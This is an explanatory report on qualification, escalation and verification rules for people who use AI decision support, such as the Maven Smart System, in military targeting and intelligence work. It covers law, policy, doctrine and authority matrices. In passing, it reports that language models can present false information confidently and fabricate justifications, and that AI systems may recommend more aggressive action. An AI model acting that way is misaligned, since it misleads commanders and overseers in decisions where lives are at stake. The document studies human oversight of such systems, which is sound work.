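# Qualification, escalation and verification rules for people who use AI in military and intelligence decisions

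## How AI enters military and intelligence decisions

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to produce information, rankings or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Armed forces use such systems to find possible targets in imagery, match weapons to those targets and plan supply. Intelligence staff use them to sort intercepted messages and draft reports. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack a target by itself once someone has switched it on, a decision support system leaves the decision to a person. Rules on qualification, escalation and verification determine whether that person may act on the output, when they must refer the decision to someone else, and what they must check before acting.

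Militaries have had decision support software since the 1970s, and the early versions ran on decision trees that engineers wrote by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Machine learning replaced much of that manual work with patterns drawn from data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of a present-day system. It takes in data of many kinds, generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its store of knowledge with other authorised users, and exchanges data directly with other military systems. Automation and direct exchange matter to people drafting rules because they can turn an output into a formatted order without anybody retyping it. Retyping was slow and caused errors, but it also meant that somebody read the output.

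### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, a platform from the data-analytics company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. The wider programme is still called Maven, and the Smart System is the software people use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Palantir's list of baseline capabilities: battlespace management, target management, AI-enabled planning, computer-vision detections, generative AI, and help with deciding which intelligence allies may see. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

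More than 20,000 people used the Maven Smart System in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, have licences, and NATO allies use the system too. Since October, the Marine Corps has let personnel at any level of the units it lists get accounts, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

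Maven now has more users and more uses. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Marine units file their operational situation reports through an app inside Maven, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the platform is used for logistics, readiness and budgeting. Because a Marine filing a routine report and an officer choosing targets may use the same platform, a supervisor can infer very little about what someone is competent to do from the fact that they have an account.

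The AI inside the platform changes as well. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions until a contract dispute in 2026 over limits on its use. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon's technology chief was saying Maven had moved to other models months earlier, and that users had Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. Someone who has learned how one model behaves can end up using a different one through the same interface.

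There is a strong case that AI tools save time and labour. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such tools his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a 2003 cell of more than 2,000. CSIS goes further and writes that Maven can speed decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The comparison of the two cells doesn't support that claim, because it covers staffing and pace but not how often either cell chose the wrong target.

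### From a satellite image to a commander's screen

An Army targeting officer described the path of a single detection in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. With some details from CSIS, it runs roughly like this:

1. A satellite takes an optical or radar image.
2. A computer-vision model searches the image for the kinds of object it has learned, such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, and marks each find. Maven can show the find as a yellow box.
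3. The detection appears at once on a live map layer that the whole staff can see. An image analyst accepts or rejects it, and those verdicts help improve the model.
4. Analysts and an artillery intelligence officer compare the detection with documents that the commander approved beforehand. These state which enemy equipment is most worth attacking, how accurate and recent a location must be, and how and when to attack.
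5. The detection moves to Target Workbench, the part of Maven where targets receive a priority. Maven can also propose aircraft or batteries for the strike and rank them on grounds such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The commander or a delegate approves. The software then sends the target and the order to the firing unit, and sensors watch the result.

By the time a commander looks at the screen, the system has already marked an object, assigned it a priority and listed some options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Staff officers have always done this too, but a commander can ask them why something is missing from the list. It is much less clear whom to ask about an object that the model never marked.

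None of this means that AI is running a war. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official said people had wrongly drawn that conclusion from the Pentagon's public demonstration of Maven.

### From intercepted messages to a written assessment

Text reaches commanders by a different route. Suppose a listening unit collects 60 radio messages from an enemy brigade over two days. Software transcribes and translates them. A language-processing model then pulls out names, places and apparent intentions, and links them to fuel trucks detected by satellite. An analyst asks a language model for a half-page assessment. The main sentence of the draft says the brigade will probably move south within 48 hours. The analyst edits the draft, a senior reviewer approves it, and the sentence goes into the commander's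 morning briefing.

Most of these components exist or are on sale. Wood and colleagues describe tools that extract actors, locations and intent from text, but they write only that vendors advertise language models as able to draft reports and briefings. Maven includes a tool for analysing documents that users upload. Analysts do not always choose whether to use AI. One US official told Vincent about an order to the official's own team that no product comes into the office until somebody has run it through AI at least once.

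Anyone with a fresh image can check a false detection at its map coordinate, but there is no single place to check the sentence about the brigade. It would read the same even if 40 of the 60 messages came from one officer repeating a rumour, or if a "maybe" was lost in translation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

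### The people who handle the outputs

Titles differ between countries and services, but the work divides among six roles.

- The analyst reads images, intercepts and reports, accepts or rejects what the models mark, and writes assessments.
- The system operator runs the software: choosing data layers, setting filters, querying language models and moving items through the workflow. In a small cell the analyst may do this too.
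- The targeting officer checks possible targets against the commander's lists, ranks them and proposes ways to attack them.
- The legal adviser, in US forces a judge advocate, advises on whether a proposed attack is lawful, including the harm to civilians that planners expect from it.
- The commander answers for the decision. Either the commander or a delegate holds engagement authority, the power to approve an attack on a particular target.
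- Technical staff, many of them contractors, connect data sources, update models and control access. At least 21 companies took part in developing the XVIII Airborne Corps version of Maven.

Technical staff can change what every analyst sees with a single update, even though they do not approve strikes. Probasco notes that Maven can also restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or clearance. An analyst and a commander discussing the same target may therefore see different evidence.

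### The targeting cycle

Targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, matching it with a means of attack and judging the result. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides it into six phases. The right-hand column below lists the uses of AI that public accounts of Maven describe.

| Phase | What people do | Where AI now works |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The commander states what the operation should achieve | Planning aids; public accounts say little about this phase |
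| Target development and prioritisation | Staff find, identify, vet and rank targets | Object detection, merging of data sources, ranking |
| Capabilities analysis | Staff match targets with weapons and estimate the effects | Proposed aircraft or batteries, in ranked order |
| Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves targets and assigns units | Display of options; a person approves |
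| Mission planning and execution | Units prepare and carry out the attack | Automatic transfer of approved orders to firing units |
| Assessment | Analysts judge the damage and whether to attack again | Sensor feeds and stored damage reports |

The time available for a decision depends on the type of target. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff can plan for in advance, and the standard US planning cycle for air attacks takes 72 hours. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up unexpectedly. For these, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage), followed by assessment. If the target is a launcher that is about to drive away, staff may not have time for a check that they could complete within a three-day cycle.

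AI is also used far more in some parts of the cycle than in others, but keeping it out of a process doesn't make that process safe. Staff have recently built the priority list for air attacks mostly in spreadsheets and slides, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who warn that mismatched versions could lead to harm to civilians or friendly troops.

### Automation bias and the human "in" or "on" the loop

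Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it leaves out, despite contrary evidence. An analyst might accept a "launcher" label although a second photograph shows a crane, or overlook a real launcher because no yellow box surrounds it. The second mistake is harder to catch because nobody reviews a detection that never appeared. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the bias to be worst where a system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation and events move fast, and a busy targeting cell largely fits that description.

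Officials often answer such worries by saying that a human is in the loop. A person is in the loop if the process stops until they act, and on the loop if it continues unless they step in. One workflow can contain both. In the XVIII Airborne Corps account, detections appear on the whole staff's map without an analyst having to confirm them first, but an attack cannot proceed until it is approved.

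A Pentagon official told Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that under department policy a human operator "has always been in the loop". Even if that is true of every strike, it shows only that somebody approved each one. It does not show how long they had to decide or what evidence they could see, both of which rules for users can address.

### Qualification, verification and escalation

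Three instruments do most of that work:

- Qualification is a formal finding that a person has shown the skill a role requires, with an expiry date and grounds for withdrawal. CSET recommends examinations for people who use these systems in lethal operations.
- Verification means checking a particular AI output against evidence that does not depend on that output.
- Escalation means passing a decision to a higher or more specialised authority, such as a senior commander or an imagery expert.

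Qualification, escalation and verification rules depend on one another, as an example with invented figures shows. At two in the morning, a model marks 40 objects as rocket launchers, and one analyst has 20 minutes to accept or reject them, or 30 seconds each. One of the objects is actually a lorry with a well-drilling mast. The analyst is qualified and suspects the mistake, having seen it in training. But checking with a second sensor would take an hour, and the roster lists nobody who could grant the extra time or take over the decision, so the analyst has to guess despite the training.

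Even with the hour, an unqualified operator might not verify the launchers properly. Ordered to confirm each launcher from a second source, the operator might open another map layer, find a launcher symbol at the same spot and record a confirmation, even though the symbol came from the original detection.

Escalation alone only passes the problem to the duty officer, who on a bad night receives all 40 items. If nobody on the shift can say what looks wrong with number 17 or has gathered separate evidence, the duty officer sees the same yellow box they did.

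Verifying an individual output is different from system testing, which evaluates the AI system before and during use. If testers find that 95 percent of a model's launcher detections are correct, an analyst should expect about two false ones among 40 similar detections, but can't tell from the test result which two are false. One correct detection also doesn't show that the model is sound. Probasco reports that soldiers working on Maven once noticed a model performing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. The soldiers discovered this problem with the system by watching many outputs.

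Strategists also use "escalation" to mean the worsening of a conflict, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways do when they warn that AI systems may systematically recommend more aggressive courses of action. A tired watch officer who reads "avoid escalation" in a standing order could take it as an instruction not to wake the commander, so "conflict escalation" is the safer term for the strategists' meaning.

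## What existing law, policy and doctrine require

People who write rules for a targeting cell or an intelligence watch must follow several layers of law and policy that they can't change. They need to know which layer each requirement comes from, because that determines who can waive it.

| Layer | What it can do | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty and customary law | Binds the state, and in serious cases exposes individuals to prosecution | No commander, minister or board. A state can leave a treaty, but customary law still binds it |
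| Statute | Binds the armed forces and the executive | The legislature, or an official whom the statute itself empowers |
| Presidential memorandum (US) | Directs executive departments and sets deadlines | The president |
| Departmental policy | Sets conditions for buying, testing and using systems | The department's head, or officials with delegated power |
| Doctrine | Describes how forces should normally work | The commander, in exceptional circumstances |

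The ranking differs slightly in American courts, which treat a treaty and an act of Congress as equals and apply the later one when they conflict. The United States is still responsible to other countries if it breaks the treaty. Rules of engagement, the orders on when and how the military may use force, can be stricter than everything in the table, but they can't permit what the law forbids.

### Additional Protocol I

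Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that added rules on the conduct of attacks to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain and Australia. The United States signed but never ratified it. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as law, still binds American forces. The US government accepts that customary law includes a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

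Under Article 57, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, the attack must be cancelled or suspended.

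The treaty doesn't forbid anyone to rely on an AI recommendation, and it sets no accuracy threshold above which a recommendation counts as verified. The recommendation is one piece of the information the planner has to weigh. Most of the argument will be about the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the treaty, it said it understood the word to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

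In a hypothetical case, a model labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher, and a second sensor could look at it in an hour. If the vehicle seems about to fire on a town, waiting probably isn't feasible, and the staff must rely on faster checks. If it is parked and nothing suggests that it will move, the staff have time to wait, and it is hard to see a lawful reason for skipping the second look. A rule to "confirm with a second source where time permits" repeats the legal test without helping anyone apply it.

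The rule is harder to apply when headquarters causes the shortage of time. The night analyst with 40 detections and 20 minutes may well have done everything feasible. But the commander planned the attack too, and could have assigned another analyst or cut the number of targets. On a sensible reading of Article 57, the commander's duties therefore include providing adequate staff and setting a manageable tempo, the rate at which decisions must be made. The text doesn't state this explicitly, and a commander's lawyer could argue that no one can plan a war as if analysts were unlimited.

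Article 57 also leaves some doubt about how far down the ranks the verification duty reaches. Switzerland originally accepted the article's planning duties only for officers at battalion level and above, but later withdrew that reservation. In a modern targeting cell, a sergeant who accepts a detection may contribute more to the choice of target than the colonel who approves the list, so the safer course is to write the verification duty into both jobs.

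Article 36 applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A missile needs such a review, but whether a program that ranks targets needs one is disputed. The argument against is that the program destroys nothing by itself. The argument for is that if it determines which objects the staff consider attacking and with what, it is arguably part of a method of warfare. A state can avoid the dispute by reviewing the software anyway. The unit using the software then needs to know what the reviewers assumed. If they assumed that an image analyst would confirm every detection, a unit that drops this step is using the system in a way that nobody has reviewed.

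Articles 86 and 87 cover command responsibility. Superiors can be liable for a subordinate's breach if they did not take all feasible measures within their power when they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to conclude it was happening or about to happen. Commanders must also make sure that subordinates know their own obligations under the treaty, so training has a legal basis as well as a practical one.

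A false detection is not by itself a breach by a subordinate, and an honest mistake after proper checks may not be one either. Records matter more than the error rate here. A commander might, for example, receive a weekly summary showing that one shift accepted all 900 detections it reviewed, at an average of four seconds each. The figures wouldn't prove that anyone broke the law, but the commander would find it difficult to claim afterwards not to have known how the shift was working.

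### Acts of Congress

Congress uses its annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, to impose duties that the Pentagon can't waive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three on autonomous weapons. The Secretary of Defense must tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on such weapons, and explain the reasons. The Secretary must also report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires notice to Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

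The same act also sets broader requirements for AI. The Institute for Law & AI highlights the requirements that the Pentagon set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI and develop a standard way to assess the models it already uses. Lawfare notes another provision that requires each intelligence agency to track matters such as efficacy, safety and fairness.

Nearly all of these requirements fall on senior officials and call for reports, committees or frameworks. The sections do not set out what an analyst should check before accepting a detection.

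### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unlike an autonomous weapon, a semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

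The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government defended this as deliberate flexibility, because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, operations and even functions within one weapon. According to the Service, human judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though it is often misread as requiring someone to steer the weapon by hand.

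The directive is more concrete about training. The military departments must certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures so that they can exercise that judgment, and must review the training periodically. Controls must be readily understandable to trained operators and give clear feedback on the system's status. These requirements are close to qualification, but the directive sets no expiry date for an individual's certificate and no grounds for withdrawing it. An operator could also complete a course without showing that they can catch a bad recommendation.

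Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review for urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only the senior review, so it does not let the Deputy Secretary excuse a service from training its operators or allowing for human judgment.

The directive is much less useful to people who use AI decision support systems, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A platform such as the Maven Smart System would normally be excluded. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue potential targets to operators or prioritise selected ones, and the Pentagon's dictionary counts a weapon's related equipment as part of the weapon system. The same ranking software might therefore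 be covered when built into a missile launcher but excluded when run on a staff officer's laptop, although a user could make the same mistake with either.

Software that carries out several steps makes the boundary harder to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and execute actions for a headquarters fit in the directive's categories. The article also works through a case that any targeting officer could face, in which a brigade sends drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The question is whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks in the area that are thought to have belonged to the formation.

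Under the directive, a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific target group, so the drones can't treat "any tank of this type" as the operator's selection. The directive leaves open how long the original selection lasts after the group breaks up. A local rule can settle this by limiting each approval to a set time and area, and by requiring a new decision if the target changes in a way the approver did not consider.

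The "verification and validation" that the directive requires is system testing, so someone who reads that a system has passed verification may wrongly conclude that its outputs need no further checks.

### The January 2026 strategy and its waiver board

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in January 2026 to speed up adoption. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Hegseth's order of 9 January required the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. The strategy also created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements.

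Drafters should now read any testing step, certificate or approval that only Pentagon policy requires as one the board can waive, even where the original policy had no waiver clause. On a plain reading, this could include the operator training in Directive 3000.09. The board cannot waive statutes or the laws of war. It is unclear whether Congress would be told of a waiver of the training. The fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers issued "under" the directive, and a lawyer might argue that the board issues its waivers under the strategy instead.

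There is a reasonable case for a board that can remove requirements. Approvals can take so long that staff keep using older, more error-prone tools, and a requirement written for a missile may make little sense for software that changes every month. But a requirement can serve a legal duty without mentioning it. For example, a local rule might require two people to look at each AI detection before it becomes a target. If the rule cites only a departmental testing policy, it may disappear with the policy. If it also states that the second look is how the unit meets its duty to verify targets, whoever drops it has to explain what will replace it.

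A practical remedy is to print the source beside each rule, for example "Article 57 and customary law" or "departmental policy, waivable", so that an officer who receives a waiver can see which requirements it has removed.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also states that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and calls for testing the systems they adopt.

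The memorandum replaced President Biden's memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had included human oversight and operator training for AI uses it classed as high-impact. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the new text for giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Anyone revising an older unit rule may want to check whether it still cites the withdrawn guidance.

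Three of the memorandum's orders matter most for drafters:

- The Secretary of War, the title the administration uses for the Secretary of Defense, had to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September.
- The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to develop and implement an AI curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October. It should teach people to use AI in line with guidance and to understand what current systems can and can't do.
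- By the same October date, they had to submit standard methods for testing AI to two White House officials for review.

The update to the directive is late. Just Security still described it as pending on 24 July, and no public report of a reissued version had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 text is the one to use. It is harder to tell whether the curriculum and testing methods are late, because the memorandum doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the curriculum and calls for publication of the methods only "where appropriate". They may exist on classified networks. A unit shouldn't write rules that depend on them until it has them.

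Even a finished curriculum would not amount to qualification. The order calls for training and literacy, but it doesn't require an examination or bar people who haven't taken the course from particular decisions. The memorandum also creates no right enforceable in court, so a missed deadline is a matter for the president and Congress.

### The revised targeting doctrine

Doctrine sets out how staff should do the work. US joint publications are authoritative, but a commander may depart from them when exceptional circumstances call for it. Doctrine can assign a check to the targeting officer or place it before the commander's approval. An attack that the law forbids is still unlawful even if it follows doctrine, and departing from doctrine is not automatically unlawful.

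The US military approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg described it on 25 June, but the text is unpublished. Drafters without access to the text have only the 2018 edition and Bloomberg's account, which shouldn't be given equal weight.

Even an accurate report about doctrine can leave open what the doctrine requires. Suppose an article quoted a requirement for personnel to "review" AI recommendations. The quotation would be evidence that the doctrine contains the word, but taking it to mean that two people must compare every recommendation with an independent source would be interpretation. "Review" could equally mean that one officer reads a list before pressing a button, and the next paragraph of the doctrine might define the word or exempt urgent targets. A drafter with the right clearance should quote the publication directly. Others can leave a marked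 place in their rules for the doctrinal reference and, in the meantime, base the check on the legal duty to verify the target.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Both chambers of Congress worked on rules for military AI during 2026. They took different routes, and the difference matters for decision support.

Liang describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. To give those phrases some content, it would require that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its action, that controllers receive adequate monitoring data, and that the system keep records of target selection data and logic. The committee also proposed an incident repository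 and a ban on using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

Senator Mark Kelly's provision in the Senate draft of the defense bill aimed to keep authority over lethal force with humans, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The same draft broadly favoured more military AI. It also gave much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds, so the law could have created checks that few people were available to perform.

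The House version was less detailed but applied directly to the work of targeting cells. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the Pentagon update its policies for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. The policies would have to cover approval, testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid revalidation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists the committee's examples: operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendations.

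Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Clark argued that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also wanted Congress to oversee these tools, but he worried that controls suited to an early model might stay in force after better models arrive, causing forces to miss opportunities. The House wording allows some flexibility because it directs the Pentagon to base its requirements on risk and doesn't fix them in statute. The drawback is that the Pentagon decides how strict they are.

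The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on, but its announcement doesn't state which AI provisions survived. Congress must still pass the agreed text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), before it can become law. A drafter would need to look for the AI provisions in that text, because the summer versions are out of date. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* had urged legislators to include robust AI provisions.

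### Britain, NATO and Australia

An American unit may share a headquarters and a target list with allies who work under other policies. Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in 2024. NATO's six principles of responsible use, which date from 2021, cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Australia issued a defence AI policy in March 2026.

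The British policy says more about training than NATO's principles do. It covers AI across defence, including software that isn't part of a weapon, and expects suitably qualified and experienced people to do the work, though it sets no pass mark for targeting officers. Each major part of the ministry must also have a senior officer responsible for AI. NATO's principles contain no training standard, which is unsurprising in a short text that 30 governments had to accept.

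NATO and Britain use similar language on human judgment. NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, wording that closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. Britain requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life, and its policy on weapons that select and attack targets refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". The British wording puts more emphasis on working out the means of control in advance, but someone must still decide what suits the context.

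A combined headquarters is most likely to run into trouble with record-keeping. Under JSP 936, teams should document a system and its risks as they develop and use it. NATO asks for AI that is understandable and transparent, with procedures that others can review. These expectations mainly concern the system, and they don't clearly require an analyst to record why they accepted a particular detection or which image they compared it with.

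Australia told the UN arms talks in 2019 that it relied on a layered "system of control" that ran from legal review and design through training to use and later evaluation. Officers in a combined headquarters should compare Australia's March 2026 policy with their own on the same three points before they agree on a common procedure. If the policies differ, the simplest solution is usually to apply the stricter training and record-keeping rule to everyone who handles a shared target. This takes time, and a small contingent may not have enough qualified people to do it.

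### The case for and against "meaningful human control"

Campaigners and a number of governments want rules on autonomous weapons to require "meaningful human control". They object that a military can interpret "appropriate" human judgment however it likes. A military that wants faster strikes and also decides how much judgment is appropriate will be tempted to require less. Requiring "meaningful" control would at least rule out cases where a person approves a strike without the time or information to decide otherwise. Supporters also want someone to remain answerable for what a system does. A commander who could not foresee or stop its actions is hard to blame, and victims may find nobody more responsible.

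American officials have resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" for years. "Control" suggests operating the weapon by hand, and more manual control doesn't always mean less harm. A missile that guides itself may hit a military target more accurately than one that a tired operator steers. A ship's defences may have to react to incoming missiles faster than anyone can approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US paper which argues that automated identification and tracking can reduce civilian casualties.

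Critics add that the rival phrase is no more precise, and Just Security calls both ambiguous. That seems right, because a watch officer would need as much explanation to follow "meaningful" as to follow "appropriate."

For decision support, the choice between "human control" and "human judgment" matters less than the debate suggests, because a person approves the strike in either case and officials can claim both. Supporters of "meaningful human control" are right about what can go wrong, but a drafter can address their concern without adopting their phrase. The rule can state what evidence the approver must see, how much time they must have, and that they may refuse without proving the machine wrong. American policy already allows such a rule. The objection about self-guided missiles doesn't apply here, because a staff officer choosing tomorrow's targets rarely has to react to an incoming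 missile.

### What a drafter can rely on

The table covers public rules as they stood in early December 2026. Classified orders may fill some of the gaps.

| Subject | Required | Recommended or proposed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a target | Everything feasible to verify it (Article 57; feasible precautions under customary law) | House bill: policy on human involvement in AI-supported decisions | A minimum check for an AI detection |
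| Training | US certification for operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | NSPM-11 curriculum, ordered but not confirmed; examinations, as CSET advises | An expiry date and pass standard for users of decision support |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" for US weapon systems | Senate bill: "ultimate human responsibility" | An agreed test of what is appropriate |
| Records | Auditable methods and data sources, under Pentagon policy | Senate bill: records of target selection data and logic | A duty to record why a person accepted an output |
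| Legal review | New weapons, means and methods of warfare (Article 36; US policy for weapons) | Review of targeting software as well | Agreement on whether such software must be reviewed |
| Escalation | Cancel or suspend an attack if the target proves to be civilian | Referral of doubtful outputs to a named authority | A common trigger for that referral |

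## Drawing authority boundaries in doctrine

An authority boundary is a written limit on what a given person, or the AI, may decide or start without someone else's approval. Law and departmental policy leave most of these limits to the people who write doctrine and unit orders. Vestner (2021) argues in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* that doctrine is well suited to setting them because it applies to every service and can forbid handing certain functions to AI. Before writing any limits, a drafter has to find out which decisions the AI affects, including those less visible than the approval of a strike.

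### Listing the decisions

A practical way to build the list is to follow one output through the headquarters and note every point where somebody acts differently because of it. In the case of the lorry with the drilling mast, which a model marked as a rocket launcher, an analyst accepts the detection and someone diverts a drone from another task to look at it. A targeting officer ranks it, a planner picks a weapon, and the commander approves the attack. Afterwards an analyst sees burnt metal and reports a launcher destroyed, so the intelligence staff lower their count of enemy launchers. The model's mistake has affected six or seven decisions, some of them after the strike.

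The drafter can then sort the decisions by four properties. The entries below are illustrations.

| Decision | Consequence if the output is wrong | Can staff reverse it? | Tempo | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone for a second look | Lost drone time, a gap elsewhere | Yes | Minutes | Recommends |
| Drop low-ranked detections from the screen | A real launcher goes unseen | Only if someone looks at the dropped items | Seconds | Executes |
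| Tell the commander that a brigade will move south | Troops go to the wrong place | Partly, until they move | Hours | Drafts the text |
| Take a building off the no-strike list | A clinic loses its protection | Yes, until an attack | Hours or days | Informs |
| Approve an attack | People die | No | Minutes to days | Recommends |

The consequences of a decision, and how reversible they are, should determine how senior the decision-maker is. Tempo determines whether that person has to delegate in advance, since a general may not be reachable when a decision is needed within 90 seconds. The AI's role determines what the person needs to see and whether the software itself needs limits.

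It is safer to ask whether someone would notice a mistake before the next step depends on it than whether the mistake could be reversed. For example, anyone could restore a dropped detection, but nobody will know to do so if the screen never shows it.

### A matrix for AI-assisted targeting

A matrix proposed in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, would give each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role its own line of doctrine. It covers five phases (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; target development; target acquisition; engagement; assessment of effects), three tempos (deliberate, dynamic, time-sensitive) and three AI roles (decision support, recommendation, recommendation with execution). All 45 of the resulting cells are empty in the proposal.

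The table fills in five of them as examples. Its labels for the AI's roles are "informs", "recommends" and "recommends and executes", because a system that recommends targets is also a decision support system.

| Phase and tempo | AI's role | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development, deliberate | Informs | A target analyst may nominate a building that the software has linked to an enemy unit, citing a source the software did not use | Changing the building's no-strike status |
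| Target acquisition, dynamic | Recommends | The targeting officer may move a drone to follow a vehicle | Treating the vehicle as identified because the software matched it to an earlier track |
| Engagement, time-sensitive | Recommends | The duty strike commander may approve an attack on a launcher in a set area if staff expect no civilian casualties | Approving any other type of target on the same terms |
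| Engagement, time-sensitive | Recommends and executes | A ship's captain may switch on automatic defence against incoming missiles, for a set sector and period | Automatic fire at crewed aircraft or boats |
| Engagement, deliberate | Recommends and executes | Nothing | All use: staff have days, so a person can approve each attack |

A blank cell should mean that nobody may use AI in that way. Otherwise, if a software update adds an "execute" button, a unit can argue that no rule forbids pressing it.

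The matrix leaves out consequence, so a launcher in open desert and a launcher beside a clinic fall into the same cell. A drafter can fill that gap with the system armed forces already have for sorting attacks by expected harm. The matrix also covers only targeting, so it has no place for the sentence about the brigade moving south. A drafter can fix this by adding a row for intelligence assessments. About ten rules, each with a list of the cells it covers, would probably be enough in place of 45 separate ones.

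### How commanders already delegate engagement authority

The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes how US forces tied approval to expected civilian harm. A collateral damage estimate (CDE) is a structured forecast of the harm a planned strike would do to civilians and civilian objects. Analysts worked through up to five levels, and the fifth estimated casualties. Rules of engagement could set a casualty cut-off. If the estimate exceeded it, the target was classed as "CDE 5-High" and went to a separate review for sensitive targets.

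Suppose, for illustration, that the cut-off was two. A task force commander with delegated authority could approve a strike with an estimate of one, but had to send a strike with an estimate of three up for approval, however sure the staff were about the target. The type of target also mattered. A strike could be sensitive because of its political consequences or because the blast would reach across a border, and some targets needed the defence secretary's or the president's approval whatever the estimate.

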